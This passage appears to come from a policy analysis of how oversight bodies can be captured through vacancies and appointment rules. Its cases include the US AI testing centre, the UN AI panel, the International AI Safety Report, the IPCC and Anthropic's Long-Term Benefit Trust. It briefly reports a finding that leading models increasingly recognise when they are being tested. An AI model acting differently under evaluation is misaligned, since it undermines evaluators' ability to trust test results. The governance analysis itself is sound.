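That makes the centre different from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks and has had no confirmed director since January 2025. The president's first nominee waited more than a year for the Senate before withdrawing in April 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Palantir CISO Michael LoSapio Nominated to Lead CISA*. The Department of Homeland Security had moved the acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, to another job that February. His replacement, Nick Andersen, came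 from another senior post at the agency, which another acting official then had to fill. A vacancy at the top can therefore leave acting officials in several posts.

Raman's position is unusual because he is both the acting director and, as head of NIST, the director's superior. He doesn't need the acting job for his career, which may make it easier for him to resist pressure. But he might sensibly give way over one AI report to protect NIST's budget and laboratories. The arrangement also removes a layer of protection. Normally, a director who gets an improper request can ask the head of NIST for support, and the head of NIST can refuse to pass such a request down. Raman now has to fill both roles while running the rest of the agency.

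The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows how much an acting leader can do. When its director resigned in November 2017, the president made his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, acting director while he kept his budget job. Mulvaney, who had supported abolishing the bureau when he was in Congress, ran it for about a year. Two months after his appointment, he asked for no new money for the bureau's next quarter, saying its reserves would cover the costs.

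Acting leaders aren't always weak or hostile. A career deputy who is close to retirement and doesn't want the permanent job may be more independent than a political appointee. Gaps between permanent leaders are hard to avoid, since directors die, fall ill or leave at short notice, and a careful search takes months. A gap becomes suspicious when the appointing authority could easily end it and doesn't.

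### Research on vacancies

In *Control without Confirmation* (2021), Christina Kinane tested whether presidents leave posts empty on purpose. Most earlier research had treated vacancies as a by-product of slow nominations and fights with the Senate. Kinane argued that a president can nominate someone, use an acting official or leave the post empty, and that the choice depends on what the president wants from the agency. Leaving the post empty helps a president who wants the agency to do less, while an acting official helps one who wants it to do more, or do something new, without first having to win over the Senate.

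She collected data on Senate-confirmed posts in the executive departments from the Carter to the Obama administration and compared the status of each post with the president's priorities for that agency. The results broadly fitted the theory. Posts were more likely to be empty where the president wanted to shrink an agency's work, and more likely to have an acting official where the president wanted to expand it. Presidents of both parties did this, so it isn't peculiar to the Trump administration.

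The study can't show why a particular post is empty, because presidents don't record their reasons and some just can't find a candidate. It also covers only posts that need the Senate's approval. The vacant post at the testing centre doesn't need that approval, so the use of acting officials to avoid a Senate vote doesn't explain the vacancy. A president might leave the post empty to limit the centre's work, but an administration that moves the centre's officials closer to the White House may want to use the centre rather than shrink it.

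In *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (2023), Christopher Piper and David Lewis note that between 15% and 30% of the top posts in the US government are empty at any given time. They combined records of vacancies during the first Trump administration with a survey in which federal executives rated how well agencies performed. Agencies with vacancies at the top got lower ratings.

Vacancies might hurt an agency's performance because temporary leaders put off long projects, other agencies take them less seriously, and good staff leave if they don't know who will be in charge next year. Poor performance could also partly explain the vacancies, since presidents may neglect agencies that already perform badly and good candidates may turn down jobs there. The ratings are also opinions, and executives who resent a vacancy may judge the agency more harshly because of it.

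Poor performance may help someone trying to capture an institution, even if the acting leader doesn't cooperate with them. A testing centre that takes nine months to assess a model is less of a nuisance to developers, and its slowness gives its opponents a reason to cut its budget.

### The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes between governments, shows how far one determined government can take this. The body had seven members, three of whom heard each case. They served four-year terms, renewable once. Member states appointed them by consensus, so any one state could block an appointment.

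American governments of both parties had complained for years that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers, missed its 90-day deadline and treated its own past rulings as binding. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, citing his rulings. The Trump administration blocked every new appointment from 2017. Members left, mostly as their terms ended. On 10 December 2019 two of the last three departed, and the body no longer had the three members it needed to hear a new appeal. The last member left in November 2020. The Biden administration continued to block appointments.

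The United States only had to keep blocking appointments and wait for the members' terms to run out. It didn't have to prove misconduct or persuade anyone to vote with it, whereas removing José Bustani from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had required a two-thirds majority of the votes cast. Long terms would have slowed the process but wouldn't have saved the body.

A government that loses before a panel, the equivalent of a trial court, can keep the ruling from ever becoming binding by filing an appeal that nobody can hear. The United States did this itself in January 2023, after panels had ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The European Union, China and other members agreed in 2020 to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators instead, but the United States did not join.

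The same treaty has a much better rule for appointing panels. If the two sides can't agree on panellists within 20 days, either can ask the organisation's director-general to choose, and the director-general must do so within ten days. The treaty provided no such default for the Appellate Body, and one government was able to shut it down. Panels have kept hearing cases since then, although the same governments have the same reasons to obstruct them.

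The American complaints weren't frivolous. A country that thinks a court has exceeded its powers has few ways to make other members listen besides blocking appointments, because changing the rules also takes consensus. A default rule removes that leverage, so it works best alongside another way to raise such complaints, such as a regular review of the body's mandate.

### Ways to cover a gap

A holdover rule lets leaders stay after their terms expire until a successor arrives. Jerome Powell could use such a rule to remain on the Federal Reserve Board. The rule removes the benefit of delaying an appointment, since an authority that appoints nobody keeps the person it already has. But it doesn't fill the post when a leader resigns or dies. It also leaves leaders unprotected once their terms expire, because the appointing authority can end the holdover at any time by naming a successor.

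Insiders can also abuse a holdover rule. Frederick Prehn's term on Wisconsin's Natural Resources Board ended in May 2021, but he refused to leave, and the state senate didn't confirm the governor's choice to replace him. In 2022 the state's supreme court ruled 4–3 that the end of his term had not created a vacancy, and he stayed until December. A holdover should therefore have a limit, perhaps six months. The founding law should also contain the rule. The WTO's Appellate Body had written its own rule letting departing members finish their cases, and the United States complained that the body had no right to extend its members' service.

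Automatic succession by a named deputy also covers sudden departures. Its weakness is that the outgoing leader may pick the deputy. On his last day at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the director promoted Leandra English to deputy, and she claimed the post of acting director under a law that gave it to the deputy in the director's absence. The president appointed Mulvaney under a different law. For a few days both claimed to be in charge, and English sued. A federal judge refused to remove Mulvaney, and English dropped the case in 2018. To avoid such disputes, a law should state that its succession rule overrides all others. The deputy should also be chosen by the same process as the director, well before any vacancy.

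Deadlines often fail to limit how long acting officials serve. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act generally lets an acting official fill a Senate-confirmed post for 210 days. Once the president sends the Senate a nomination, however weak the candidate, the acting official can stay past that limit. Trump nominated Mulvaney's successor within days of the limit, which let Mulvaney stay for another six months. Departments can also give a vacant post's duties to someone without calling that person "acting". William Perry Pendley led the federal Bureau of Land Management this way for 424 days before a judge ruled the arrangement unlawful in 2020. None of these limits applies to the testing centre's director, because the post doesn't need the Senate's approval.

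The appointing authority may also face no penalty for missing a deadline. If the only consequence is that the post must stay empty, a government that wants it empty has no reason to hurry. Letting another body appoint by default solves this problem. For example, if the commerce secretary did not choose a director within 120 days, the national auditor could choose one from the existing shortlist. A hostile secretary would then have to choose someone and defend the decision, or lose the power to choose. The secretary could still make a bad choice just before the deadline, and lobbyists would turn to the auditor as well. Even so, this seems the strongest of the remedies, because the secretary would no longer benefit from delay.

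An institution probably needs a combination of these rules. A deputy chosen in advance could take over on the day of the vacancy, and only a permanent appointee could replace that deputy. After 120 days, the default would apply. The acting leader would have the director's full powers, including the power to publish, so that nobody could hold back a report by saying it should wait for a permanent director.

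### Putting the centre into law

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants Congress to make the centre a permanent unit of NIST, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports. The bill that a House committee advanced in June 2026 is also meant to give it a legal basis.

A permanent centre could still have a temporary director. Unless the law also covered the director, the Commerce Department could go on choosing one without a deadline, dismissing one after four days, or leaving the job to the head of NIST. To prevent this, the bill would have to specify how the government chooses the director, how long the term lasts and who takes over during a vacancy. Limits on dismissal are the riskiest part, since the Supreme Court's recent rulings leave their validity in doubt. Succession rules look safer for a post that the Senate doesn't confirm, because the department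 still chooses the permanent director if it acts in time. If it didn't, and the power to appoint passed to an officer who answers to Congress, such as the national auditor, a president might challenge the arrangement in court. Giving that power to the head of NIST would avoid the challenge, but Raman can already recommend a candidate and the post is still empty.

The bill should also deal with reporting lines. It could require any change to whom the director reports to be in writing and to take effect only 30 days after Congress receives a copy. The president could still bring the centre under the White House, and might have good reasons to. But he would have to announce it, and staff who got an informal request before the change took effect would know whom they worked for.

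## Scientific panels whose members are approved by states

An international scientific panel needs governments to listen to it, and they seldom listen to experts they had no part in choosing. But a government with a say in the choice can use it to keep out critics or remove a chair it dislikes. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments makes its findings irrelevant to policy. Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to have more influence over the UN's new AI panel than they got.

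### How the UN panel gets its members

The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. It publishes a report every year but may not prescribe policy. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), divides the choice of members and leaders into four steps:

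1. The UN Secretary-General publishes an open call with criteria. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and keep doing so if they get a seat.
2. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people for their expertise, balancing regions and genders and giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve.
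3. The General Assembly appoints the members for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, not as delegates.
4. The members elect two co-chairs from among themselves, one of them from a developing country and the other from a developed one. They can also elect as many as three vice-chairs.

The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. About one applicant in 65 got a seat. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN's digital office and two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, reviewed the candidates. Nearly all of the selection therefore happened inside the UN, before any government voted. The resolution doesn't require the Secretary-General to publish a shortlist or say which candidates had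 a government's backing. A government that wanted to keep someone out would have had its best chance by objecting privately at this stage.

All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029. Unless the rules change, a single list from the next Secretary-General will then fill the whole panel. Staggered terms would prevent this. The Assembly could, for instance, draw lots so that about a third of the members left each year. The resolution also has no rule on whether members can serve again, who can remove them or how to fill an empty seat. José Bustani's dismissal from the chemical weapons organisation showed that a founding text with no rule on dismissal may not protect officials from being removed.

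Governments, acting through the Assembly, may also decide whether to continue the panel during a review in the session that opens in September 2027, about halfway through the members' terms. The panel's first comprehensive report is due the same year (United Nations, 2026), so its members will be writing it while governments consider whether to keep the panel. Some governments may oppose the panel in the review. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

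### The vote of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of members for the AI panel by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 states took no part. At the same meeting the Assembly filled two seats on another UN body without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

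The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and she criticised the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members (AP, 2026). No selection rule could have met the objection about overreach, because it concerned the panel's existence. The complaint about transparency is stronger, since outsiders can't see why these 40 people were chosen over more than 2,500 others.

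Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov of Russia. He is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank, and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Ukraine's delegate said these ties raised "serious concerns" about a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine couldn't vote against Neznamov without voting against the other 39. Voting this way makes it harder for a powerful state to block a good scientist it dislikes, but also harder for any state to block a doubtful choice. It also protected the two Americans on the list, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, who got their seats although their government voted no.

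The conflict rules look weaker than the appointment rules. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists their employers as Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The founding resolution allows this, whereas the EU's scientific panel excludes anyone who is not independent of AI providers. Oweke notes that governments from both North and South wanted to keep the UN panel independent of big technology companies, so it is odd that they barred UN staff but not developers' staff.

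The resolution doesn't require the UN to publish members' declarations of interest, or require any member to stand aside from a topic. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found no individual declarations in the panel's first publication, but they say this isn't evidence of capture. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the developers it assessed. If the UN published the declarations, outsiders could check claims like this member by member.

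### What the panel has done so far

On 3 March 2026 the members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. Bengio is a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Ressa is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Both were still co-chairs in September.

The panel published its first work, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July, after three months in which it met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report warns that AI capabilities are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It also notes that leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that most countries lack the expertise to assess such models. Several of these findings would be unwelcome to developers, and some to the American government,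 so there is no obvious sign that either softened the text.

Tucker and colleagues criticise the report for presenting a smooth consensus where 40 experts from different fields must have disagreed. They also point out that its emphasis on frontier models and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They don't doubt these members' integrity. But if the panel doesn't explain how it ranks topics, readers can't distinguish a considered judgement from the preferences of a few insiders. (One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.)

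The panel has to write its own rules, because governments couldn't agree on any. In February Britain's delegate urged the members to settle how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided. In July Tucker and colleagues were still asking for a clear method. Letting the panel set its own procedures keeps governments out of them, but the co-chairs and their allies could rewrite a rule they found inconvenient.

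The panel could also be captured through its secretariat. Oweke reports that member states didn't want the UN's digital office to run the secretariat, because UN bodies compete for mandates and money, but the head of that office, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates it anyway. As a safeguard, the staff who help with drafting report to the panel on the substance of the text and to a separate institution, the United Nations University, on administration. The UN has also stated publicly that nobody in its system reviews or approves the findings. This arrangement is in writing, unlike the US testing centre's informal reporting to the White House.

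### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, supported a different model, the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on the most capable AI systems. One person has the final say over the report. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Neither states nor scientists voted on his appointment.

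Under the rules set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair picks the writers and senior advisers and decides the report's scope and final wording. Governments nominate people to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts, but they can't remove text. If the advisers can't agree, the chair decides, and those who still object can have their view recorded in a footnote or appendix.

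The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026. Advisers nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD commented on it. The United States attended the Bletchley summit but isn't among the 29 countries, and the report doesn't explain why. The report could still come out without a US nominee, which is an advantage over any body that needs every major state to agree. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed drafts, but the writers had to consider their comments, not accept them.

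Britain's AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded in Quebec. The British institute depends on a government whose policy could change, and the ministry that published the rules no longer exists. Mila's role gives the secretariat some protection from British ministers, but Mila's staff might one day have to challenge a chair who has close ties to their employer.

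The rules include no procedure for choosing, removing or replacing the chair. They cover only the first report and call for a review before any later one. The government's notice about the rules, last updated in July 2025, has a new list of advisers but no new rules. If Bengio fell ill a month before publication, nobody would clearly have authority to settle the final text. Britain would probably name a successor, since it named him, but other governments might not accept the choice.

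That gap matters more because the chair has so much power. A developer or government that controlled the chair would also control the authors and the wording. Bengio's standing makes him an unlikely target, but his successor won't inherit it. He leads both this report and the UN panel, and two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are members of the UN panel. Governments that want a second opinion on AI risk may therefore get it from some of the same people.

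### How Robert Watson lost the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has reviewed climate research for governments since 1988, and its member states elect the chair. Robert Watson, a British-born atmospheric chemist who had worked at NASA and in President Clinton's White House, became chair in 1997. He spoke bluntly in public about the dangers of warming.

On 6 February 2001, 17 days after George W. Bush became president, an ExxonMobil lobbyist named Randy Randol faxed the White House a memo that included the question "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" The memo called Watson the choice of Al Gore, Clinton's vice-president, and recommended keeping Clinton-era officials out of decisions on the panel. It also suggested bringing in Harlan Watson (no relation), a congressional aide who later became the chief American climate negotiator. The Natural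 Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obtained the memo under freedom-of-information law and published it in April 2002.

The United States did not renominate Robert Watson and instead backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist who ran an energy research institute in Delhi and was a vice-chair of the panel. On 19 April 2002, three days before Bustani's dismissal, governments meeting in Geneva gave Pachauri 76 votes, Watson 49 and José Goldemberg of Brazil seven.

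There were respectable arguments for choosing Pachauri. Both previous chairs came from rich countries, but poor countries made up a majority of the members, had done less to cause climate change and expected to suffer more from it. Pachauri knew energy and economics, which were becoming more important as governments turned from whether the climate was changing to what they could do about it. His critics objected that he was not a climate scientist. In The New York Times, Gore called him the "let's drag our feet" candidate.

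### How much ExxonMobil's memo explains

The memo shows that someone at ExxonMobil wanted Watson removed and had access to the officials who could help. The administration then did much of what the memo suggested. Industry influence on the American position is therefore quite likely. The memo can't prove it, because a Republican White House had its own reasons to drop a scientist it associated with Gore.

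The evidence that the American position determined the result is weaker. The United States had one vote out of 132, and many developing countries would presumably have supported the first serious candidate from a developing country whatever Washington wanted. The ballot was secret, so nobody can count the votes that American lobbying changed. Most likely, a coalition with different motives produced the result. ExxonMobil and the White House wanted a quieter chair, while other governments wanted posts distributed more fairly.

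If replacing Watson with Pachauri was meant to weaken the panel's findings, it failed. Under Watson, in 2001, the IPCC judged it "likely" (a probability of at least two in three) that most of the recent warming came from greenhouse gases. Under Pachauri, it raised this to "very likely" (above 90%) in 2007 and "extremely likely" (above 95%) in 2013. In 2007 Pachauri accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on behalf of the panel, which shared it with Gore.

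The evidence for human influence had also grown, so these reports can't show what Watson's panel would have concluded from the same research. But they are strong evidence against capture in the sense of lasting control. Part of the explanation is that hundreds of authors write the IPCC's chapters and separate co-chairs lead its working groups, so a new chair can't easily change a conclusion. A similar campaign against the chair of the International AI Safety Report would be a much greater threat to the report, because that chair decides the wording.

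Watson's defeat may still have done damage that the reports don't show. Future chairs had learned that they could lose their government's support by speaking plainly, and nobody can measure how many interviews they declined as a result.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a rule for replacing a chair who leaves mid-term. When Rajendra Pachauri resigned as chair in February 2015 after a colleague accused him of sexual harassment, which he denied, a vice-chair, Ismail El Gizouli of Sudan, became acting chair until the election that October. The UN's AI panel could easily adopt the same rule, since its founding resolution already allows for vice-chairs. The International AI Safety Report would first need to create the post of vice-chair.

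### Four tests of a state's power

The three bodies give governments power at different points:

| Test | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one state block a candidate? | Not by its vote, but it can lobby the Secretary-General | Britain chose the chair; each state nominates its own adviser | Not alone, because a contested election goes to a vote |
| Can a government recall its national? | No rule allows or forbids it | Probably, if the person is its adviser | Not during a term, but it can refuse to renominate |
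| Can a bloc take the chair? | One of the two co-chairs at most | No, because there is no election | Yes, with enough votes |
| Can states edit the findings? | No | No, but advisers can record dissent | Yes, in the summary |

A government that wanted a panel member to resign wouldn't need a formal right of recall. Members of the UN panel have each promised not to accept instructions from any government, but a member's own government may employ them, pay for their research or control their family's passports. Neznamov works for a state-owned bank, and Yutaka Matsuo chairs the Japanese cabinet's expert committee on AI strategy, though neither fact shows that these members take orders. The resolution doesn't require departing members to explain why they left. Pressure to resign would be less worthwhile if each departure required a short public statement of reasons and the replacement came from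 a reserve list instead of from the same government.

A bloc would also find the UN panel's co-chairs harder to capture than the IPCC's single chair. By nationality, 19 of the panel's 40 members come from China or the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, which is two short of a majority. They serve in a personal capacity and have no duty to vote together, but even if they did, one post would have to go to a developed country. This rule would also have answered the best argument against Watson in 2002, because he and Pachauri could have led the IPCC together. A majority could still choose a weaker scientist over a stronger one from the same group of countries.

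The IPCC gives governments the most power over the text. They approve its Summary for Policymakers line by line and by consensus, so one persistent delegation can hold up a sentence. In 2014 governments removed figures showing emissions by countries' income group from a summary, because the grouping seemed to imply which countries ought to cut emissions. The figures stayed in the underlying report, which governments accept as a whole, but far fewer people read that report.

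This procedure has a large benefit, because a government that has agreed to every line can't easily dismiss the summary as foreign propaganda a year later. The UN's AI panel and the International AI Safety Report don't give governments control over their text, so governments can ignore it more easily. Their approach still seems better for AI, because the IPCC takes six or seven years over each cycle of reports, according to Oweke, and an AI report that old would describe models nobody uses.

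A compromise would give states a forum for debate but no control over the findings. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an Oxford proposal from the time of the negotiations, recommends an advisory council of 40 member states and a separate committee of 15 to 20 technical experts. Oweke reports that developing countries wanted a similar link between governments and the panel, but rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. The rich countries' caution was reasonable, because a council with power over the budget or the agenda could punish the experts for a finding it wasn't allowed to edit. A council would be much safer if it could only suggest questions and had to do so in public.

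### The case for regional balance, and its cost

Experts tend to study the problems they see in their own part of the world. A model may work well in English and badly in Hausa, or refuse a dangerous request in one language and answer it in another, and a panel with nobody from Africa might not think to check for such problems. Regional balance also helps the findings gain acceptance in more countries, since a minister in Kampala has more reason to trust a report if a Ugandan computer scientist helped to write it. Such trust matters particularly for AI because so few countries can check the findings themselves. The panel estimates in its preliminary report that the United States and China together have 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

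The main drawback of allowing only two members per nationality is probably a shortage of specialists. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, but those countries can hold at most four of the 40 seats. The UN could surely find 40 excellent scientists among 2,600 applicants under almost any rule, but finding enough people who had recently tested a frontier model would be harder, and the limit may exclude some of them. Panels can compensate by consulting outsiders, as the resolution allows, but outsiders don't vote on the report's conclusions.

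Nationality is also a rough measure of perspective. Eight of the panel's members hold or have held posts at American universities, but only two of them are American. The member from Iran teaches at Carnegie Mellon, and the members from Senegal and Latvia teach at Princeton. This reduces the loss of expertise, but it makes the panel less diverse than its members' nationalities suggest. It may also give the United States, which voted against the panel, leverage over more members than any other government has, through visas and research grants.

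Regional balance also lets governments give a good public reason for removing a chair when their private reason is a bad one. In 2002 a government that wanted to be rid of Watson could say that it was a developing country's turn, and many of its allies in the vote sincerely believed this. A body can reduce the problem by deciding the order in which regions hold the chair years ahead, before anyone knows which chair will be inconvenient. A government could still oppose a particular scientist, but it would have to argue about the scientist's record.

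## Trustees who choose their own successors: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Governments, investors and managers have no part in choosing the members of a self-appointing board. Many universities, hospitals and charities have such boards, and Anthropic set one up in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees can now elect a majority of the company's directors.

### Strengths and weaknesses of self-appointing boards

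In 1816 the state of New Hampshire tried to take control of Dartmouth College, whose 12 trustees filled their own vacancies. The legislature enlarged the board to 21 and gave the extra appointments to the governor and his council. The existing trustees sued, and in 1819 the US Supreme Court ruled that the college's charter was a contract that the state couldn't rewrite on its own, so the governor couldn't add his appointees to the board.

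Letting trustees choose their own successors makes a board harder for outsiders to capture, but it also keeps out anyone who might correct a board that goes wrong. Trustees tend to choose people they know and expect to get on with. Each choice may be sensible, but after ten years the board may lack a kind of expertise that nobody decided to drop. Trustees can also grow friendly with the managers they oversee, who supply most of their information and meet with them far more often than critics do.

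The Hershey Trust in Pennsylvania is probably the closest older parallel to Anthropic's trust. It holds most of the votes in the Hershey chocolate company for the benefit of a school, and its board picks its own members. In 2002 the board tried to sell the company, but gave up after the state's attorney general, who supervises charities, went to court. In 2016, after years of complaints about the board's pay and spending, the attorney general's office got the board to accept ten-year term limits and the departure of some long-serving members. In both cases, a public official with the right to sue corrected the board. Anthropic's trust isn't a charity, so its drafters had to decide who would have that right.

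### The design of 2023

Anthropic describes the original structure in a post, and its outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The lawyers know the documents well but can hardly be neutral about them.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This form allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic created the trust to change the directors' incentives by giving people with no money at stake some of the votes on board membership.

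The trust votes through a special class of shares, Class T, that only it holds. In 2023 these shares let the trust elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and the number was due to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The company also had to give the trustees advance notice of certain major actions. Trustees could ask for any information they reasonably needed, but the company could withhold confidential customer data or refuse requests that would take clearly unreasonable effort.

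Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect new ones. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views.

Trustees serve one-year terms, and the other trustees decide whether to renew them. Terms this short would leave a regulator very exposed to ministers, but ministers have no role here. Morley and colleagues present frequent re-election as a form of accountability, but it also makes the trust fairly easy for insiders to control. If a simple majority is enough, three trustees can drop the other two within a year. Neither of the 2023 accounts describes a way to remove a trustee before the term ends.

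The trustees' duty to consult Anthropic gives the company a weaker but permanent influence over appointments. Anthropic can't veto a candidate, but trustees who have to work with its chief executive may hesitate to choose someone he has argued against. He can also make his case at every appointment, even as the trustees change.

The rules on enforcement also favour the company. Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue if the trustees neglect their duties. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which exists to achieve an aim, so its founding agreement has to name someone else who can sue. Morley and colleagues list the company itself and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but mention nobody who could sue on behalf of the public. If the trustees became too lenient, most of those entitled to sue would be benefiting from that leniency.

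The 2023 design allowed three ways to change the trust's powers:

1. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
2. The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. After that, presumably, the trustees would have been negotiating with people they had chosen themselves.
3. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could impose a change without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow over time.

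The third route is an override, and the designers called it a failsafe.

### The trustees

The trust has changed a good deal since its first five members took their places:

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | 2023 | |
| Kanika Bahl | International development | 2023 | Apparently around the start of 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good | 2023 | Apparently around the start of 2026 |
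| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, which researches security and public policy | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Technical research on AI safety | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | June 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January 2026 | |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics, former chair of the Federal Reserve | 2026 | |

Christiano was the only one of the eight trustees with a career in technical AI safety research. He left to become head of AI safety at what is now the US testing centre. Matheny left to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. A board with strict conflict rules can lose its specialists this way, whereas a retired central banker has fewer conflicts.

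The trustees took a long time to replace the two who left. From April 2024 to June 2025 the trust had three members instead of five, so two people would have made a majority.

The reasons Anthropic gave for the later appointments also differ from the trust's original aims. In 2023 Anthropic expected the trust to focus mainly on extreme events, for example by making sure the company's leaders check future models for catastrophic risks. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic's president said his judgement would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. When announcing Cuéllar's appointment, Anthropic stressed his experience of law and government at a time when, it said, states are adopting AI quickly. These are serious subjects, but a company can get advice on them without giving the adviser a vote on who sits on its board.

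### Seats on the board

The trust has also been slow to use its main power, which is electing directors. It was due to elect its first in 2023. In 2024, the company expected it to gain a second seat in July and a third in November.

| Seat | Available from | First filled | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2023 | May 2024, by Jay Kreps | Up to a year or so |
| Second | July 2024 | May 2025, by Reed Hastings | 10 months |
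| Third | November 2024 | February 2026, by Chris Liddell | 15 months |
| Fourth | After the board grew to seven | April 2026, by Vas Narasimhan | Short, if any |

Kreps runs a software company, Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell worked in the White House under President Trump, and Narasimhan heads the drug company Novartis. Anthropic didn't say that the trust had chosen Liddell. The pseudonymous writer loops worked this out by elimination in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, since other shareholders had elected the remaining directors.

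Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April 2026 gave the trust's directors four of the seven board seats. They lost that majority less than six weeks later, when Kreps resigned on 22 May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, when loops described the board.

That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other shareholders. Under the company's certificate of incorporation at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken a tie between the two groups, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Directors don't necessarily side with whoever elected them, and there is no public sign that a vote split this way. Even so, by leaving the seat empty, the trustees strengthened the managers the board is supposed to oversee.

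The trustees could have filled the seats themselves, whereas at the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body one government blocked the appointments. Candidates' conflicts of interest may have slowed the search, but 15 months is a long time. A default rule would help here too, such as letting one of the trustees temporarily take an empty seat.

### The share offering

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement, the document American companies need before selling shares to the public. It published the statement on 26 October and amended it a week later, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and that trading began on 19 November.

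The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors |
| F | Founder LLC, a company set up by the co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
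| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |

Classes T, F and E carry no right to profits. Under the description of Class T, the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove that class's directors, which implies exceptions. These directors will make up a majority of the *authorised* seats, but as the summer of 2026 showed, that doesn't guarantee a majority of the sitting directors.

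According to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), the first draft of the registration statement had no founder share and left the main control with the trust. A later draft added one, Class F. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its existing shareholders to approve the change.

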